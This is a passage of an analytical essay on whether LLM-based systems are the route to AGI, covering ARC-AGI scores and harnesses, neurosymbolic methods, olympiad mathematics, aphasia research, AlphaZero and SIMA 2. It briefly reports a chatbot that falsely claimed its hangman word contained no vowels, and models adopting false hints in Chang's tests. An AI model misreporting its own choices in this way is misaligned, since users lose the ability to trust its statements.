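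Patel replied that Chollet was calling the same ability "skill" in people and "memorization" in models. He pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet answered that a model that could really learn so efficiently should find ARC puzzles easy, because they are much simpler than a language. He said he would change his mind if a model adapted on the spot to something absent from its training data.

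The early scores supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although developers had greatly increased the scale of training. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

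OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to write out long chains of reasoning. A model trained this way can propose the middle-cell rule, test it on the larger ring, and try another rule when that one fails. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which had the same format as the test puzzles but were different puzzles.

The result refuted the broad claim that systems built on LLMs cannot adapt to new puzzles, but not the narrower claim that pretraining alone will not teach them to. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, which did not reason at length before answering, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version that followed. Chollet (2025) maintained the narrower claim in the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, saying that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

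ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can combine familiar concepts in new ways. OpenAI's o3 scored only 3%, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to a copy of ARC Prize's results on Longterm Wiki. Software from the company Poetiq, which used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its answers over repeated attempts, reached 54%, at $30 per puzzle compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% in July 2026. Reported scores therefore rose from 3% to about 90% in less than a year and a half.

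### Tiny networks without language

Small networks never trained on language also did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, has 27 million parameters and scored about 40%. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than some LLMs thousands of times larger.

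The Tiny Recursive Model works on a puzzle x by keeping a draft answer y and a set of numbers z that serves as its working memory. The same small network f updates them in turn:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times
y ← f(y, z)

The network repeats this cycle up to 16 times. During training, software compares the draft with the correct grid after each cycle, so the network learns to improve an imperfect answer. Reusing a few layers lets it do many rounds of computation, much as an LLM does by writing intermediate tokens.

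These models show that a system does not need language pretraining to solve many ARC puzzles. They are much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because each was trained on ARC puzzles and little else. Their developers created more training examples by rotating the grids and swapping colours, and also trained the models on the worked examples from the test puzzles. A recursive network trained this way cannot, for example, summarize a letter. The low score on ARC-AGI-2 also suggests that the method worked less well when puzzles combined several rules.

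### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with 135 small games. The player receives no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved every game, while the best frontier model scored 0.37%.

Those two results are on different scales. The people had only to finish, but a model's score also depends on how few actions it takes:

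level score = min(1, (human actions / model actions)²)

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model scores 25% if it takes 20 actions and 1% if it takes 100. The baseline is demanding because it comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. Later levels also count for more.

Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that its average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A player who completed every level but used 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a player never understood the game, although the models, which scored below 1%, were clearly doing very badly.

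eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that one critic thought the scoring was designed to make models look bad. Chollet replied that models do well only when people build elaborate software around them, and that this software contains the human intelligence. An experiment with Duke University supports him. With a harness that people had written by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's authors knew and 0% on one they did not.

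| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | – | – |
| o3 (2024) | 75.7–87.5% | 3% or less | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | – | – | 0.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | – | 62.7% |

### What the two Astra scores measure

A harness can also lower a model's score. Before Astra's release, OpenAI investigated why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

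In hangman, a player has to choose a word and remember it without writing it where the other player can see. A model that cannot keep a private choice between turns may have no word to remember. In a conversation described on the same forum as o3's 3% score, a chatbot said that its word contained none of the letters A, E, I, O, U or Y, then revealed it as "schmaltziness", which contains three of them.

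OpenAI changed two settings. One retained the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of its previous length. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that the settings and costs are public. He ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format.

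ARC Prize therefore tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness, in which the model decides what to write down and carry forward, and a Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own retained reasoning and compaction. The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
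|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so it is the fairer way to compare models. It also tests whether a model can decide what it will need to remember. The Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with its usual memory features. People who played the games kept their memories from one move to the next, so the adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

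TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. This is hard to explain if the adapter helps mainly by preserving long private reasoning, because with no reasoning effort there should be little to preserve. The adapter may help more by keeping a better record of past moves. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning state that OpenAI's software stores.

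With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

ARC Prize, whose analysis Chollet and others reviewed, concluded that Astra had met the test's standard for building a model of an unfamiliar environment and using it to reach a goal, but not that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. Before Astra's result, the game developer Lukas Donkers, who worked on ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the test would not prove AGI, but failing it would be good evidence against it.

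### How unfamiliar the games were

Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs within a game, but not what the player learned beforehand. Chollet's formula divides by both. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games may learn a new one in very few moves, much as an experienced gamer does.

Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the test games. The article reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less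 familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same kind, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later. If a model had such training, its scores would still be evidence that it can adapt, because it has to discover the rules of each new game, but only within a familiar genre. That is less than Chollet means by building new roads. To test whether Astra can go further, developers could give it an interactive task from a genre invented after its training ended and compare its first attempts with those of people who were also new to it.

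### The case for explicit symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks fail on unfamiliar problems because they learn patterns rather than rules. A rule such as f(x) = x contains a variable, so it works for every value of x, including untried ones. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* describes a simple neural network that learned to copy binary numbers. All its training examples were even, so they ended in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, it tended to answer 1110, because it had learned what to do with each digit separately and the last digit had always been 0.

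He proposes neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and operations on them. The network handles perception and identifies what may be relevant, while the symbolic part stores facts about particular things and applies rules exactly. Such a system can apply a rule to cases far outside its training data. People can also inspect and correct the rule, which is much harder with billions of weights.

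The copying example does not show that all neural networks have the same limitation. Marcus's network had separate connections for each digit, whereas a transformer applies the same operations at every position and can use attention to copy what is there. A transformer can therefore learn to copy unfamiliar material, but experiments are needed to determine how reliably it learns harder rules.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how well symbolic methods work alone. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for short programs that turn each example input grid into its output grid, using hints about objects and patterns to choose what to try. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each puzzle. When they combined it with NVARC, the neural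 system that had won the previous year's competition, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This supports the claim that the two methods have different strengths. But Claude Opus 5 has since scored nearly three times as high without a hand-built symbolic part, though at much greater cost.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. In the games, Astra described objects and mechanisms in a compact notation of its own, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for the next change to a mechanism. Marcus adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify.

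The notation supports Marcus's claim that symbols are useful for reasoning about unfamiliar situations. But Astra devised the notation itself, which counts against his further claim that engineers have to build the symbolic machinery. Marcus could reply that a network may write rules down and still fail to follow them, whereas a program applies them every time. Researchers could test this by giving Astra a correct set of rules and steadily longer problems, and recording when it first breaks a rule.

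### Olympiad mathematics with and without a formal system

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, is a clearer test of whether symbolic methods are necessary. In 2024, two Google DeepMind programs that relied on formal systems together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. A language model proposed steps, and a search explored possible continuations. People first had to translate the contest problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas the students had nine hours in total.

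The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a symbolic engine that derives all the facts it can from a diagram. When the engine can't finish the proof, the model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line segment, and the engine tries again. In tests of the original AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad geometry problems, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the model's suggestions.

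A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. It explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and did not need Lean translations or a geometry engine during the contest. The contest's coordinators graded the proofs.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the problems were different and the underlying models had improved. But it refutes the claim that an LLM-based system needs a separate formal system to reason at this level. Formal systems may still have helped produce training data, and they remain useful for checking proofs, because Lean will reject a proof with a subtle gap that a grader can miss when the proof is written in English.

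Olympiad problems are new each year, but they have a recognizable style, and decades of solutions have been published. Someone who accepts Chollet's distinction can see the gold medal as a sign of very high skill at a familiar kind of problem.

### Claims about research mathematics

Solving an open problem rules out one kind of memorization, since a model cannot have seen a solution that nobody has found. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. It concerns networks of points and links that stay connected when any one link is removed. According to the conjecture, every such network has a collection of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice.

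The proof would be a major result if correct. But OpenAI mentions it only in passing in its article about ARC-AGI-3 and names no outside mathematician there who has checked it, so the article alone is not enough to treat the conjecture as settled. Alberto, a commentator, also says that refuting a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős has become easy for the newest models, but this description doesn't verify any particular result.

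How much checking a result needs depends on its form. A counterexample can be easy to confirm, because anyone can calculate whether it contradicts the conjecture. A long proof in ordinary language needs specialists to read it. A proof in Lean requires less trust because software checks the steps, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Even a verified proof of an open conjecture would leave some doubt about how novel the model's reasoning was, because it might have combined standard techniques from thousands of related papers. Human mathematicians often do the same, so this is no reason to dismiss the achievement. Research mathematics tests models on very hard problems in a field with an enormous literature, while ARC-AGI tests them on puzzles that are easy for people but deliberately unfamiliar. Neither tests problems that are both hard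 and unfamiliar, such as working out the principles of a science that does not exist yet.

The number of failures matters too. A company that tries a thousand open problems and solves ten has done something valuable for mathematics, but an employer who needs a particular problem solved would want to know that the company failed on the other 990.

### Success by the LLM and success by the additions

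Some people reply to Marcus that LLM-based systems are already hybrids, because they write programs, run them and search through possible answers. This is true of many of them. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. An ordinary computer then executed the rules in these programs exactly, as Marcus would want.

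The model wrote the programs and the interpreter ran them, so it would be wrong to credit the LLM alone or to call the system a vindication of hand-built symbolic AI. A fair way to assign credit is to check where the problem-specific knowledge came from and how removing or replacing each part changes the results.

An LLM in the narrow sense succeeds only if the pretrained network solves the problem without further training or tools. An LLM-based system can use such additions, and it succeeds if they are general-purpose and the model works out the solution. The additions are responsible for the success if people built the solution into them, or if a much weaker model would do equally well with them.

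| Result | What surrounded the model | Where the credit belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 97.1% on a known game | A harness that people wrote by hand | Mainly the additions |
| Astra, 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Notes that the model chose to keep | The LLM-based system |
| Astra, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's general memory features | The LLM-based system |
| Astra in PRO-LONG | A way to run code | The model for the programs, the interpreter for running them |
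| AlphaGeometry, 25 of 30 problems | A geometry engine | Both parts, since the engine alone solved 14 |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO gold | Parallel lines of reasoning | The LLM-based system |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its memory features. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW notes that the two used different harnesses. Replacing Sol with Astra on the standard harness added 54.9 points, and giving Astra the Provider Adapter, with its memory features, then added 37.2. The split might differ if the memory features were added before the model was changed, since similar settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games. By either measure, the memory features helped a great deal, but they did not contain the rules of the games, and even with similar settings Sol was still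 far from solving them.

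## Could AGI be built without a language model?

LLM-based systems deserve most of the credit for the recent results on ARC-AGI-3 and in olympiad mathematics, but their success does not rule out that another kind of system could have done the same. Someone who says language models are necessary for AGI may be making any of three claims. The ability claim is that AGI must be able to use language. The training claim is that AGI must contain a component trained on human text. The race claim is that whoever builds AGI first will use such a component, even if AGI could in principle be built without one.

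The claim that an AGI must be able to use language is close to true by definition. Reading and writing count for 10% of Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric test, so a system without language could not score above 90%. It also could not do most office jobs.

But a system can learn some language without an LLM. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an earlier game-playing agent, SIMA 1, that learned language from scratch, using the descriptions attached to recordings of people playing. It could follow hundreds of simple instructions such as "Go to the campfire", but it knew only the vocabulary of those descriptions and could not reply. AGI would need far more than this, but the ability claim does not imply that the rest has to come from predicting text.

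### What human brains show

The training claim, taken literally, is false in principle if a machine could do what a brain does. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and people had general intelligence long before it. People also need far less language than LLMs are trained on. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many as a person hears or reads in 20 years.

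A defender of the training claim can reply that children hear or see language from birth, so they too learn from human language, only more efficiently. The next question is how much human thinking depends on language. Some philosophers have held that there is no thought without language. *Language may indeed influence thought* traces this view back at least to Wilhelm von Humboldt but finds it much less common among psychologists and language scientists.

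The best evidence against that view comes from people who have lost language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some can barely handle words or grammar but can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. Brain scans of healthy adults fit this pattern. A network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds strongly to sentences, whether heard, read or signed, but not to tasks that require thinking without words.

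A later experiment from Fedorenko's group used puzzles much like those in ARC-AGI. Michalowski reports in *Separating logic and language* that two people with severe aphasia saw pairs of number lists and had to find the rule that turned one into the other, then apply it to new lists. The New York Times (2024) gives a simple example in which 123 becomes 321, so 456 should become 654. Both people did as well as a control group and could explain the rules with gestures or a sketch. Only two people with aphasia were tested, but even one clear case can show that a task doesn't require language.

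Critics question how clear these cases are. Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue that language is spread widely across the brain, and that studies miss this when they average many people's scans or subtract one task's activity from another's. If they are right, a stroke could destroy the best-known language areas and leave other parts of the language system working. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. Neither objection easily explains how people who struggle to understand sentences can solve these puzzles, since whatever language they have left is not enough for ordinary speech.

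A more important limit of the aphasia studies for AI is that the patients had used language for years before they lost it. Fedorenko and colleagues restrict their conclusion to mature brains and call the evidence about development complex and controversial. The closest equivalent in a machine would be a model that learned from text, lost its ability to read and write, and could still reason. That would not show that the model could have learned to reason without the text.

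The studies also do not rule out that text can teach reasoning. *The Larger Language Mistake* makes this point in reply to an essay, praised by LeCun, that used the 2024 review to argue against LLMs. Even if one part of the brain reasons and another puts the results into words, the words can preserve much of the reasoning's structure, and a network could learn from that structure.

### What evolution and culture supply

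Brains have a head start at birth. Transformer mentions that newborns minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face, and quotes the researcher Adam Marblestone, who suggests that people may be especially good at learning what matters in the human world. If pretraining partly replaces this head start, as Amodei suggests, an engineer who does without text would have to design a comparable one, find one by a long search, or train it from other data. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible without pretraining on text, but not how many resources it would take to build.

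People also learn much of what they know from each other. A child who grew up alone would never work out contract law or organic chemistry, so an AGI that has to match a well-educated adult will almost certainly have to read. But it could first learn to think by other means and then read, as a student does.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) recommend something like this in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They gave LLMs algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning transferred poorly from their training. An earlier version of the paper, *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (2025), proposes separating reasoning from knowledge. A network would first learn to reason by reinforcement learning (RL) on a graded series of artificial tasks, with no text prediction beforehand. The experiments are evidence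 of a weakness in the LLMs of early 2025, but they don't show that the alternative works. And if such a network later trained on a library, it would contain a component trained on human text. The training claim is interesting only if it means that text prediction has to be the foundation.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the strongest example of a machine that reached superhuman skill without human examples. In 2017, DeepMind used one algorithm to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. For each position, a network computes a probability p(a) for every move a, and an estimate v of the final result. A search then tries out possible continuations and produces better probabilities, π(a). When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

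(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the network's judgement of who is winning. The second teaches it to see at a glance the moves that the search found by looking ahead. The improved network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games against itself.

The search depends on exact rules, which DeepMind supplied and which most cognitive work lacks. The method was general, but each trained network played only one game, so the chess network could not play Go.

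RL agents can fail after much smaller changes than a new game. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics* describes an agent that has learned the video game Snake, in which a growing snake eats apples, and must now play on a larger, three-dimensional grid. A person would soon adapt, but the agent rarely comes across an apple in the bigger space, so it gets few rewards to learn from, and its two-dimensional training helps little.

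According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, DeepMind's AlphaStar could not learn the more complicated strategy game StarCraft II through self-play from scratch. It first imitated 971,000 human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top rank. This suggests that learners in large environments may need human examples to get started. But these examples were recordings of play, so they don't support the idea that a learner needs text.

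The tiny recursive networks that solved ARC puzzles without language training were specialized, like AlphaZero. David Silver's new laboratory is a bet that learning from experience alone can go much further. It has not yet released a product.

### Chang's store of patterns

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes the most explicit case for the training claim. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, he borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Chang accepts LeCun's view that LLMs are only System 1. He calls them "the necessary System-1 substrate", a store of patterns without which deliberate reasoning would have nothing to work on. He thinks AGI still needs a coordination layer that retrieves the right patterns, checks that the reasoning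 supports the answer, remembers commitments, and decides when to answer, revise or refuse.

Chang illustrates the value of the store with a test in which the minus sign means addition. He gave models the examples "7 − 4 = 11" and "5 − 2 = 7", then asked for 8 − 3. GPT-4 answered 11, while GPT-3.5 still answered 5. Over a set of similar problems, two examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 0% to 92%, but GPT-3.5's only to 35%. Chang argues that a few examples are enough when they can call up something the model already has.

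Chang's main experiments concern the coordination layer. In one, GPT-5.1 solved mathematics problems that came with false hints, and it adopted the hint 11.4% of the time. Chang then added a judge that compared the model's working with its final answer, without knowing the correct answer, and made the model try again when the two conflicted. The rate fell to zero, and the system still accepted 88% of valid hints. The size of the effect is uncertain because 11.4% of the test's 100 problems is not a whole number, and the paper also gives 11.4% as the share of adopted false hints where the working had reached the right answer.

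Even if the figures are sound, they show only that coordination helps an LLM, because Chang kept the LLM and varied what surrounded it. To test whether the LLM is necessary, he would have to keep the coordination layer and replace the LLM with another store of patterns, such as a network trained on video, and he reports no such comparison.

His own analogy also suggests that AGI needs a large store of learned patterns, but that these need not come from text. He says a four-year-old can learn to identify cats from three or four labelled photos because four years of looking around have already built up a rich store of visual patterns. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes his coordination system as working with whatever substrate exists.

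Chang says his position would fail if a non-LLM foundation matched LLMs' breadth and their ability to adapt from a few examples, without large learned priors, and stayed reliable without coordination. An AGI that combined a video-trained world model with a coordination layer would contain no LLM, but it would not meet those conditions, because it would have learned priors and coordination. So by his own test, Chang is defending the need for a large store of patterns and a way to control it, which is weaker and more plausible than the training claim.

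### Language as a starting point for RL

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, who built some of the first agents based on language models, argues that RL had been missing priors, the agent's starting knowledge, which pretraining on language eventually supplied. He treats priors as one of three parts of an RL system, along with the algorithm and the environment. Researchers long concentrated on algorithms. OpenAI then tried to turn computers and the internet into a huge collection of practice environments. It used RL to master the video game Dota and to control a robotic hand, but it never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web, and skill in one domain did not transfer to another.

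His own early work complicates this account. In 2019 he used GPT-2 as the starting point for an agent that played text adventures. The agent needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and what it learned did not carry over to the next. He concluded that people do better because they can think before acting. For example, a player might reason that the dungeon is dangerous and a locked chest could hold a weapon, so she should open the chest first.

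Yao argues that pretraining on language makes thinking useful to a reinforcement learning (RL) agent. In classical RL, adding thoughts to the list of possible actions looks like a bad idea, because there are endless possible thoughts and none of them changes the world directly. Thoughts are like empty boxes in a game where one box contains a million dollars. With two boxes, choosing at random is worth $500,000 on average, but with endless empty boxes added, it is worth nothing. Yao says a pretrained model can instead pick thoughts that lead to a better action, because it has learned how people reason about similar situations.

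An experiment at Apple supports part of this. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues kept an LLM's weights fixed and used RL to train a system around it that received camera-like images and chose actions. The system succeeded at 42% of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks, 1.7 times the rate of other common learned methods. But Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PriorZero* that an LLM's fixed knowledge may not fit how a particular environment behaves over a long task, and that an agent that relies on it too heavily explores too little.

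Yao's history is good evidence that language pretraining was the first source of priors to make RL generalize widely, but weaker evidence that no other source would work. Computing power also grew enormously over the same period, and nobody had comparable priors from video or simulated experience to try instead.

### SIMA 2

SIMA 2, DeepMind's successor to SIMA 1, shows how much a language model can add to an agent that acts. It sees the screen of a 3D video game and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. Its core is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini. DeepMind trained this model further on recordings of people playing, along with some examples of reasoning and dialogue written by a larger Gemini model, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that could be checked automatically.

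In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. The team also tested both in games neither agent had played. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task, while SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts in 26 of 50 categories. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, though all its gameplay training was in English.

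Pretraining did not provide these skills by itself. Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. The training also left SIMA 2 with lower scores than the original model on other tests, by about 15% of the original score on a mathematics test and 20% on a set of hard science questions.

The comparison with SIMA 1 cannot isolate the value of language, because the training data and methods changed along with the core model. Gemini had also learned from images, audio and video, and the web has a lot of material about Minecraft. A better test would give the same gameplay to three networks of equal size: one pretrained on text, one pretrained on video without any words, and one with random starting weights. If only the first could handle new games, that would be evidence that text supplies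 something other data cannot. The SIMA Team shows only that an LLM is a very useful place to start.

### Who defends each claim

Most people who define AGI by human abilities accept the ability claim, at least implicitly, but that claim gives LLMs no special role. Chang explicitly defends the training claim, but Chang's evidence supports a need for learned patterns, not for text in particular. The race claim has the best support. Yao comes close to making it, and his historical account and SIMA 2 both suggest that abandoning language pretraining means losing a large advantage.

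The site Transformer considers it increasingly likely that LLMs will cross some threshold of general intelligence before another approach can overtake them. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the site that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The first-person video they need is much harder to collect than text, and some start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry. LeCun's company and Silver's laboratory have each raised more than a billion dollars to pursue other approaches. Transformer's forecast would be wrong if either built an AGI without a language model before LLMs crossed that threshold.

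Even then, people might disagree about whether the AGI had been built without a language model. In one of DeepMind's experiments, Gemini watched videos of SIMA 2 playing an unfamiliar game and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 improved by training on those scores. In another version, Gemini also chose the tasks. A developer could use the same method to train an agent that had never seen text. The finished agent would refute the training claim, but its developer would still have needed a language model to make it.

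## Is building on LLMs the right route?

LLMs could be useful for reaching AGI and still be the wrong route, if the same money, researchers and time would achieve more elsewhere. Judging whether this is so requires estimating how much money and talent LLMs have diverted from other research, how much they have helped that research, and how long it would take to find a replacement.

### Chollet's charge against OpenAI

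In 2024, François Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed OpenAI for leading other laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and for excitement about LLMs that had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said that around 2015 a thousandth as many people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with him, added that open publication had produced the transformer. He thought a laboratory that keeps its research secret is betting that it will find the next breakthrough without the rest of the field.

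Chollet's estimate of five to ten years is hard to defend as time already lost. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so even if all work on alternatives had stopped then, the field would have lost only four years by the time he spoke. The rest has to be a forecast that LLMs will keep crowding out other work.

Chollet's comparison with 2015 also counts against him. If a thousand times as many people now work on AI and 99% of them work on LLMs, the other 1% is still ten times the size of the whole field in 2015. He could reply that the best researchers and the largest computers went to LLMs, which a head count doesn't measure. His complaint about secrecy is fair, but companies can keep any valuable method secret, so it isn't a reason to prefer a different technology.

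In 2024, Chollet and Knoop launched a contest with a $500,000 prize for the first team to score 85% on the ARC puzzles. Knoop expected this to take years and to require new ideas. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% later that year, though it used far more computation than the contest allowed. o3 was trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning. This was arguably the kind of new idea Knoop had asked for, but it came from a company working on LLMs. Concentrating on LLMs had not ended the search for new ideas, although it had probably favoured ideas that improve LLMs.

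### A society of small models

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal for spending the money differently. It would replace the single giant model with many small language models, each an expert in one field. A small general model would divide up a request, send each part to a specialist and combine the answers. For a question about a disrupted supply chain, it might use one model for the weather, another for shipments and a third for contract law.

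To train a specialist model, engineers would first build a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "this drug inhibits that protein". Software would then follow paths through the graph to generate practice questions with worked answers. Belova and colleagues believe LLMs reason deeply only in areas like mathematics and programming, where explicit rules already exist, and that knowledge graphs could serve the same purpose as those rules in medicine or law.

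They would choose the model with the highest value of

P / (E + λC)

where P is performance in the field, E is the energy the model uses over its lifetime, C is its financial cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a large model scores 95 and the bottom of the fraction comes to 100, while a small model scores 80 and the bottom comes to 1. The large model gets 0.95 and the small one 80. That is a sensible result for a clinic with routine questions. It is a bad way to choose a route to AGI, because the first AGI may be very expensive and still do things that no cheaper system can.

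Belova and colleagues argue mainly from energy, cost and depth of reasoning. They expect a growing library of specialists to approach the breadth of AGI, but they do not argue that it would get there sooner. Each problem outside the library requires building another graph and training another model. If people do that work, the new skill does not show that the system can acquire skills itself, which Chollet's definition requires.

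The proposal also relies on earlier spending on LLMs. Developers could start from existing models such as Meta's Llama and use stronger "teacher" models to help write the training material. The proposal is therefore an argument against ever larger general models, but only partly against LLMs. Belova and colleagues have a financial interest in the method, since they declare patent applications on parts of it.

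### What a successor could reuse

Chollet criticises LLMs for what they took from other research, but they have also attracted money for equipment that a successor could use. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and says that developers spent most of that time scaling up. A new method could start with the data centres that already exist.

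*Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, an "anti-LLM" developer and reports that it chose to train its systems on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Nvidia, which has made a fortune selling chips to LLM developers, has also invested in Ineffable, in LeCun's AMI Labs and in World Labs, which builds 3D environments. Some of the profit from the LLM boom is therefore funding alternatives to LLMs.

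These chips suit the large neural networks that critics such as LeCun and Silver want to build. A symbolic program such as AlexNot, which searched for solutions to ARC puzzles on an ordinary processor, would gain much less from them. LLM developers also compete with everyone else for chips and staff, so a rival may get less for each dollar than it would have without the boom.

### How much money the rivals have

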